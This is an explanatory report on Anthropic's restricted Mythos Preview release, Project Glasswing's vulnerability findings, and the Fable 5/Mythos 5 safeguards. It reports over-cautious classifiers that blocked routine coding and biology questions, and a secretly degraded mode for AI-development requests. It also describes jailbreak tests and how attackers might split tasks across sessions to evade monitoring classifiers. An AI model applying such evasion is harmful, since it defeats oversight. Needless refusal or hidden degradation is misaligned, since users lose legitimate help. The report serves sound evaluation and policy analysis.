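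### Why Anthropic withheld the model

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A vulnerability might let a strange video file crash a program, while an exploit for it might let the file's sender run commands on the machine. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview could do both, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives its skill with exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

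Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found many ways to crash the part of the Firefox browser that runs the code in web pages. When asked to turn those crashes into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times (Carlini, Cheng et al., *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's sandbox, which normally keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. Across all its runs, Mythos Preview used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

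Older tests had become too easy to measure the difference. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking-competition exercises that Anthropic ran from the Cybench benchmark, in each of ten trials. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a known flaw from a short description, it scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Anthropic therefore relied more on searches for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers don't know about, because a model cannot have memorised them from its training data.

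Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then checked whether each reported bug was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. If that holds for people outside Anthropic, a general release without strong safeguards would have given serious hacking skills to people without them.

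The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

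These ranges had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI also gave the model network access at the start. The results show that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Anthropic's system card summarises results from other outside testers, who found that an early version of the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

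The system card for Mythos Preview states that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, did not require it to withhold the model. The restriction therefore depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking model. Carlini and colleagues write that the hacking skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The access decision came too late to change how Anthropic trained this model, although the company later tried to limit hacking skill in some of its public models.

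### The partners and their terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. They could use it on their own and open-source code for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses). The terms allowed only cybersecurity work.

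Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic monitored the partners' requests without blocking them, because some partners needed an exploit to judge how dangerous a flaw was. It used classifiers to detect uses that are almost never innocent (such as building computer worms), riskier dual uses (such as writing exploits), and routine searches for vulnerabilities. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block the almost-never-innocent uses and most of the riskier dual uses, and it intended to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. By choosing the users, Anthropic could deploy Mythos Preview before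 those safeguards existed, but it could learn little from a few dozen trusted firms about how well blocking would work against people determined to evade it.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, though the announcement did not list those requirements.

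The choice of partners left large gaps, especially at first. All eleven named launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had too few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and it added some in the June expansion. Small firms, local hospitals and town councils mostly had to rely on partners to fix the software they use. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme, and security professionals could apply to have some safeguards lifted on Anthropic's public models. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

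### The argument for giving defenders a head start

In *Asymmetry by Design*, IAPS bases its case for differential access on the assumption that some attackers will get strong cyber models whatever one developer does. They can wait for open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, or they can steal a model or build their own. A developer that refuses everyone therefore deprives defenders of a tool and only delays the most capable attackers. IAPS complained that developers asked what harm a capability could do but seldom asked which defenders needed it.

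IAPS's three strategies become stricter as a model's abilities become more dangerous. Under *promote access*, a developer offers lower-risk tools widely and helps important defenders adopt them, for instance through early access or subsidies. Under *manage access*, it checks who its users are and controls which capabilities each one gets. *Deny by default* is meant for abilities that would make attackers roughly as capable as state hackers. Only a few defenders get these abilities, after strict vetting and under continuous monitoring. In choosing these defenders, the developer considers how much others depend on them and how securely they could handle the model.

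Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview is closest to deny by default, and its choice of partners closely follows IAPS's reasoning. For example, a repair to the Linux kernel protects millions of people outside Glasswing. IAPS also warned that the strictest strategy gives up much of the defensive benefit, and suggested offering weaker tools more widely to compensate. Anthropic did this with Claude Security, which at the time ran on the company's public models.

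The strategy works only if the chosen defenders have a real lead and use it to make software safer before others catch up. The lead was short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Anthropic released its own public model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking, less than three months after Glasswing began.

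### What the partners found

Anthropic's first update, published on 22 May and also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds within a month, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

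Mozilla's figure is more informative because it counts repairs. The total of 10,000 comes from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders could not check it because the partners kept most details secret until users had installed fixes. Some independent evidence supports a real increase. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations and found that the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access also supports an increase.

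It is harder to say how much of the rise came from the model. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that Glasswing brought up to $100 million in credits, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. Mozilla's two figures also come from different versions of Firefox. Whether the help came from the model or the money may not matter to defenders, but it matters for the access decision. If cheaper public models could have found most of these flaws, attackers could have used those models to find them too, and withholding Mythos Preview would have protected less than Anthropic hoped.

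### Why patching became the bottleneck

Alongside its partners' work, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

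Each finding has to go through several stages, most of which need a skilled person. Someone must reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainers then have to understand the report and design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

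Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they have no outside maintainer to persuade and no disclosure process to follow. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. This suggests that the slow step is getting a finding to a person with the time and authority to act on it. Neither restricting a model to elite users nor making it better at finding bugs speeds up that step.

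A flaw remains dangerous after a patch is released, until users install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call this period the "patch gap". Attackers can study the patch to identify the flaw, then exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. A strong model makes this quicker. The usual convention gives maintainers 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. It dates from a time when experts took longer to find and exploit flaws. Glasswing could therefore temporarily raise the risk for users who are slow to update, even if everyone in the programme does their job well.

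Mythos Preview could help with some of this work, and many partners used it to write patches and check new code before release. In October Anthropic also launched a free scanner for open-source projects, which sends reports directly to maintainers who ask for them, with no human review first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) notes that this speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers to check the findings. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and rejected one as invalid, though 11 duplicated known problems or other findings. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

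Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, had a worse experience. Curl, a data transfer tool, runs on a huge number of devices, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. In May they checked five flaws that Mythos Preview had marked as confirmed and found one real vulnerability, of low severity. By November Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Curl has been examined unusually well, so few serious flaws may have been left to find, but its maintainers still spend hours on reports that turn out to be wrong.

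### The ledger in November

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software. For flaws that are still secret, it publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the details but can later prove that Anthropic had them at the time. The ledger lets outsiders scrutinize part of Glasswing, and in November the security company VulnCheck used it to argue that the project was failing.

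VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 37,966 claimed findings with the 217 that the ledger marked as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings, but only 15 of the fixes had appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's breakdown of the ledger shows 4,866 more flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and 193 that it had not yet reported. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

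Comparing 217 with 37,966 makes the record look worse than it is. Anthropic had not told maintainers about most of those findings, so they could hardly have fixed them. *Glasswing*, by the German journalist Patrick Cornelißen (2026), explains that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 reported flaws with a published fix, whether or not the maintainers had replied to Anthropic, while its ledger lists only 217 as "fixed". Neither count includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement for its products, and Cornelißen thinks this may explain the review's sharp tone.

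The dashboard figures allow a fairer comparison over time. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserved the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

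The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled over the period, but nearly nine in ten still had no known patch. The number without one grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings were real. Cornelißen notes that the rate counts duplicates as valid and covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, about 17% of the total, so it is weak evidence about the other 83%. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and well over 1,600 in November. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw. Some duplicates may instead be bugs that Anthropic's own scans reported twice. But where VulnCheck is right, defenders were losing their head start while reports waited, because an attacker could have found the same flaws.

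### Objections to the programme

Soon after the launch, news outlets reported that people outside the programme had gained access to Mythos Preview. Any restricted release can leak through its users' employees, contractors and accounts. Glasswing had a further weakness because Anthropic's classifiers only monitored requests, so an intruder with a partner's account would have faced none of the blocking that Anthropic planned for the public. The announcement mentions the security requirements for new partners only briefly, but they are important because the growth to 200 organisations added more accounts to protect.

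Others accused Anthropic of hype. At launch, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it asked readers to take most of its case on trust. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity wondered whether the project was a marketing campaign. By November, he counted only 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers were known to have used two of them, but this low number is weak evidence either way, because it could mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time or that the flaws were never much use to attackers.

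Epoch AI gives the most careful response to the charge of hype, because it separates finding vulnerabilities from developing exploits. On a combined index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. For finding vulnerabilities, Epoch AI saw no clear proof of a leap and thought the main gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Anthropic therefore had good evidence for the danger it cited most, exploit development, but its longest lists of results were about finding vulnerabilities, where the model stood out less.

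Restricted access contributed to this dispute. Some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that did about as well as GPT-5.5, and sceptics concluded that the model was unexceptional. Few outsiders could check that conclusion by running the version that partners had. With a general release, hundreds of researchers would have tested it within days.

Sam Altman of OpenAI criticized Anthropic's approach, but OpenAI later reserved a cyber version of its own model for vetted defenders. This suggests that the case for restricting such models was strong enough to persuade a competitor with good reason to dismiss it. The complaint about marketing could still be valid, since a company can exaggerate a real danger.

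The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic can give some companies an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and both got a model that competitors outside the programme could not buy. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. A smaller rival would have had to pay people for that work or go without it. Amazon and Google, both launch partners, have invested in Anthropic and sell access to its models through their clouds. None of this shows that Anthropic picked partners for commercial reasons. But the stronger the evidence that access helps, including Mosk's, the more reason there is to think that excluded firms are at a disadvantage.

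Anthropic can reply that somebody had to choose, and that choosing organisations by how many people depend on their code is a reasonable public-interest rule. The rule works well for shared software, because a fix in Chrome or Linux reaches everyone who updates. It helps less with problems specific to one organisation, such as a water company's badly configured network, which no partner will fix for it. It also favours firms that are already large.

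Letting an outside body decide who got access could at least have made the decision less open to suspicion. Anthropic suggested at launch that an independent organisation of companies and public institutions might be ideal to run this work in the medium term. Six months later, it announced that Glasswing's members would move to one of three access tiers in its own verification programme, where Anthropic decides who qualifies.

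## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, two months after limiting Mythos Preview to selected defenders, Anthropic publicly released a model with similar hacking skills. The public version, Claude Fable 5, hands most requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Anthropic was now relying on these safeguards to limit misuse, which it had previously done by choosing who could use the model. Glasswing partners got the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

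Anthropic's system card for the two versions reports that, without those safeguards, the model turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of 250 attempts. The rate was 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic had previously sold to everyone. Anthropic still placed the new model in the lower of its two categories of cyber risk. It chose to add the extra safeguards, just as it had chosen to restrict Mythos Preview.

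### From request to answer

When a user asks Fable 5 to write a browser exploit, a probe examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which uses the probe's result to help determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained this classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers, giving extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent because these make large-scale abuse possible.

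If the classifier blocks a request in a Claude app, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. By default, a developer using the API gets a refusal labelled with the type of risk, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

The check runs throughout a task. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the system flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Fable can therefore begin a long attack before the system flags it. Even so, Anthropic found that Fable and Opus 4.8 had nearly identical results on hacking tasks.

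If a Glasswing partner sends the same request to Mythos 5, the model writes the exploit. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%, which gives a rough idea of how much capability an attacker loses when a request falls back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted safeguards by subject, so Mythos 5 still had some. Glasswing partners got a version without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned a separate version for biologists that would keep the cyber safeguards but drop those for biology and chemistry.

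Fable 5's cyber classifiers extend safeguards that Anthropic first tried on Opus 4.7. They cover most stages of an attack, including scouting a network and moving through it. The biology and chemistry classifiers were even broader. Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons on earlier models, but it launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked. In one exercise, two of three teams of general biologists using the model without safeguards designed better protection for a crop than all three teams that included plant disease specialists. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

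Fable also falls back when it detects distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. A successful copy could have much of Claude's ability without its safeguards, and its owner could give it to anyone, so access tiers would offer little protection. By version 5.2, Anthropic's techniques against distillation had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security.

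### How hard the safeguards were to break

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that an outside bug bounty, which pays people who find jailbreaks, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that most of this testing was on Opus 4.8, a different model with very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task |
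| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, and some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | A working Firefox exploit |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

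The bounty was easier to withstand than a real attack. Unlike real attackers, participants could not rewind a conversation after a block or, without API access, automate their attempts on a large scale. Anthropic's own red-teaming agent could rewind, which makes its low success rate more reassuring, although Anthropic also chose the tasks.

AISI's result is the most worrying. Its testers needed only a few hours to get Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not a complete long attack. AISI was still working on a method that might achieve that when Anthropic released the model. It warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by how long the testing took, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

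Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. An attacker who spends a week on a jailbreak will probably leave a record of many blocked attempts on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic notices and retrains the classifier, the attacker has to start again.

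This should work well against criminals who need a method they can use on hundreds of targets. It offers less protection against an intelligence agency, which can easily devote a week of expert work to the task and may need to succeed only once.

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon used a jailbreak to get Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models until July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because every other model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

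Anthropic's argument depends on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only those. More serious jailbreaks unlock a specific harmful behaviour or, if they are universal, a whole class of them. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

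### What the safeguards cost users

At launch, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions on average across all users, but the rates were much higher in technical work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected reports from outside evaluators. Artificial Analysis saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, and Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. LLM Stats gives a rate of 20.9% for Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

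Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted by a false positive because every step could trigger one. If a classifier flags one in 200 harmless steps, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of 100-step tasks. In the Terminal-Bench trials, Opus 4.8 also did the rest of the task after a flag, so one false positive could affect hours of work.

Security professionals complained almost immediately. DCOD's *Claude Fable 5 d'Anthropic exaspère les experts de la cyber* (2026) describes users who triggered the safeguards by asking for an ordinary encryption function, reviewing test code or submitting a link to a technical blog post. DCOD blamed rigid keywords, but the security firm 10a Labs, which spent about 20 hours attacking the classifiers for Anthropic, found that they also recognised the broader pattern of an operation. The classifiers may well have been both sophisticated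 and far too cautious, since Anthropic had deliberately set them strictly enough to block harmless requests.

The problem was worse in biology. According to Silicon Canals, Fable could not explain what a prion is without falling back. The article also quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

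Anthropic defended the broad block in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It said that building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that it preferred to give the model to people outside biology in the meantime. This was a reasonable trade for programmers and office workers, but professional biologists gained little because most of their questions were still answered by a model they could already use.

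In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained it. Biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was Opus 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with version 5.1 in September. In early testing of version 5.2 in November, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the biology figures are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks biology requests about a tenth as often as Fable 5 did at launch.

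These numbers count all blocks, including correct ones, so they are not false-positive rates. A classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, which would mean most of the reduction came from more accurate classification. To confirm this, an outsider would need to know how many of the flagged requests were harmless and how many harmful ones got through.

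### The hidden limit on AI development

At launch, Fable 5 also limited help with building frontier language models, including preparing the first and largest stage of a model's training, coordinating the many machines that training requires, and designing AI chips. Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful. The original system card, as quoted on Hacker News, stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

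*Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch, lists the three methods Anthropic named: modifying the user's prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to a model's internal activations that push its behaviour in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of weights to change behaviour). According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

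Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development, especially about helping other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban would not stop companies willing to break it. Keeping a limit on such use secret could make it harder to evade, because a developer who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it gets through.

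The secrecy caused most of the anger. Dean Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning work without telling the user. The technology blogger Robert Scoble had never seen the AI community so angry about a major model release.

The objection is strong, and it applies to safety research as much as to commercial work. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to help train a small model in order to study deception, and the classifier mistakes this for frontier development. A visible fallback would let the researcher switch to another tool, but a hidden limit may leave them with a poor training setup, so that they conclude their idea doesn't work and publish that result. Anthropic expected the limit to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected, but others couldn't easily check this because the limit was hidden. Hiding it also deprived Anthropic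 of the kind of complaints that had helped it find false positives in biology.

On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the system card. Requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to an Opus model, as in the other restricted fields, and Anthropic would tell users when this happened. The restriction was no longer secret but remained in place, and The Batch still objected that a company should not stop customers from using its product to build a competitor.

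The complaint about competition has since become more serious. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If that is right, a company that limits what its rivals can do with its models has a substantial advantage, whatever its motive. Anthropic's safety argument also becomes stronger, because the same help would speed up less careful developers.

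During training, Anthropic limited some of these skills in version 5.2, including designing language models and optimising code for AI chips. Anthropic says performance in these areas is roughly level with Opus 5.5 and that general coding did not suffer. The limit is in the weights that Fable and Mythos share, so admission to the Mythos tier cannot remove it. It also triggers no fallback or notice, but Anthropic disclosed it, and it does not depend on a classifier's prediction of what a user is working on.

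### What a benchmark score now describes

When Fable returned in July, many users thought Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company took about a day to find that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A score for Fable therefore depends on the model, its classifiers and the model that answers when they intervene. Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time without changing the weights.

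Evaluators handled this in different ways. Artificial Analysis counted the answers from Opus 4.8 as part of Fable's score. Vals AI published one set of scores with fallback and another that counted each refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The first score is closer to what a scientist using the app would experience, and the second is what a developer who left the API at its default setting would get.

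Agents' Last Exam reports separate results for the tasks that Fable completed alone. Fable passed 22.8% of these, close to the 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and well above the 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This is the best of the three estimates of the model's own ability, but it covers only tasks that the classifiers consider safe. It leaves out hacking and most of biology, where evaluators have the most reason to measure a model's skill. The evaluators could not use Mythos 5 to fill this gap because they had no access to it.

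Anthropic therefore has to test both configurations. It needs results from Mythos, without the safeguards, to find out how much harm a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do. Customers need results from Fable with the safeguards on. To check whether the safeguards work, testers have to attack Fable, including the fallback model. Every successful break in the attack tests for version 5.1 ran on the fallback model, according to paddo.

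Testing both the public and restricted versions may still not be enough to assess the model's safety. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time through the API and Mythos 5 did so 54% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. In Claude's own app, where Fable 5 also had a system prompt from Anthropic, the figure was 96%. In this case the system prompt mattered far more than the difference between the two versions.

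Anthropic first listed Fable and Mythos side by side in a benchmark table for version 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench because cyber safeguards had intervened in tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's product page shows that the November results for version 5.2 again mix the two configurations.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific tasks) | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
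| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | not given | 67.7% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | not given | 76.3% | 67.6%, without safeguards |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known flaws) | not given | 89.6% | 81.3%, without safeguards |
| Design of proteins that bind to a target | not given | 85.1% | 82.6%, without safeguards |

The first row suggests that the safeguards now barely reduce performance on ordinary scientific work. The last three rows cover abilities that Fable's users mostly can't reach. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so neither the Mythos score nor the score for the newer Opus 5.5 applies. A buyer who read only the highest number in each row would overestimate what Anthropic sells to the public.

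The restricted version's lead also depends on the test. Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more flaws than Opus 5.5 on CVE Rediscovery, but the two were roughly level at finding vulnerabilities on Anthropic's other evaluations, according to a footnote cited in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Security teams that qualify for Opus 5.5 with fewer safeguards may therefore gain less from Mythos than the CVE Rediscovery result suggests. Many will have to try both models on their own work to know whether Mythos is worth applying for.

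### Keeping data as a condition of access

Some businesses use AI only if the provider deletes their prompts and answers immediately, an arrangement called zero data retention. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic announced it would keep all traffic for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud. It promised not to train models on this data or use it for anything except safety. It also promised to log every time a person looked at the data, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

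The stored data is part of the plan to make jailbreaks slow and costly. An attacker can divide a task into harmless-looking requests and send them over several days, so that no single conversation triggers the classifier. Anthropic can detect this only if it can compare the requests. It also needs old conversations to find out whether anyone used a newly discovered jailbreak before the company fixed it.

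The retention rule was meant to improve safety, but it kept some users away. DCOD reports that Microsoft restricted its use of the model because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to carry out its verified evaluation, so the public did not get that independent measurement of the model. The test is useful only while its questions stay secret, and running it would have left them on Anthropic's servers for a month.

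In September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Prompts and answers stay in the customer's infrastructure, and an automated system checks them there for misuse. By November, Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe were among the customers trying it in a private beta. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is widely available, some customers who already had zero data retention can keep it, including eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who use Mythos 5.2. These are exceptions to a rule that in June was supposed to cover all traffic, and some of them apply to the version with the fewest safeguards.

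The new system may satisfy banks and software companies that cannot let their data leave their control. It also makes Anthropic rely more on the automated monitor to detect attacks as they happen, because the company will have no copy of the data to search when it learns about a new jailbreak. Attacks spread across several customers may also be harder to detect, since each customer's infrastructure will hold only part of the evidence.

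## Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5: limiting hacking skill in training

Claude Fable 5 can write exploits, but its classifiers stop most users from getting them. In its cheaper Opus models, Anthropic also tried to limit hacking skill itself, starting with Opus 4.7, and it left cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. By July 2026, this had helped Anthropic release a strong public model with much lighter restrictions, but within two months the next Opus model had caught up with the restricted tier.

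### Opus 4.7 as a trial

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 the week after it announced Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was the weaker model on which the company had planned to try its new cyber safeguards. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, that is, to lower them relative to its other skills. The announcement didn't describe Anthropic's method, but a developer might try this by filtering texts on exploits out of the training data or by dropping hacking exercises.

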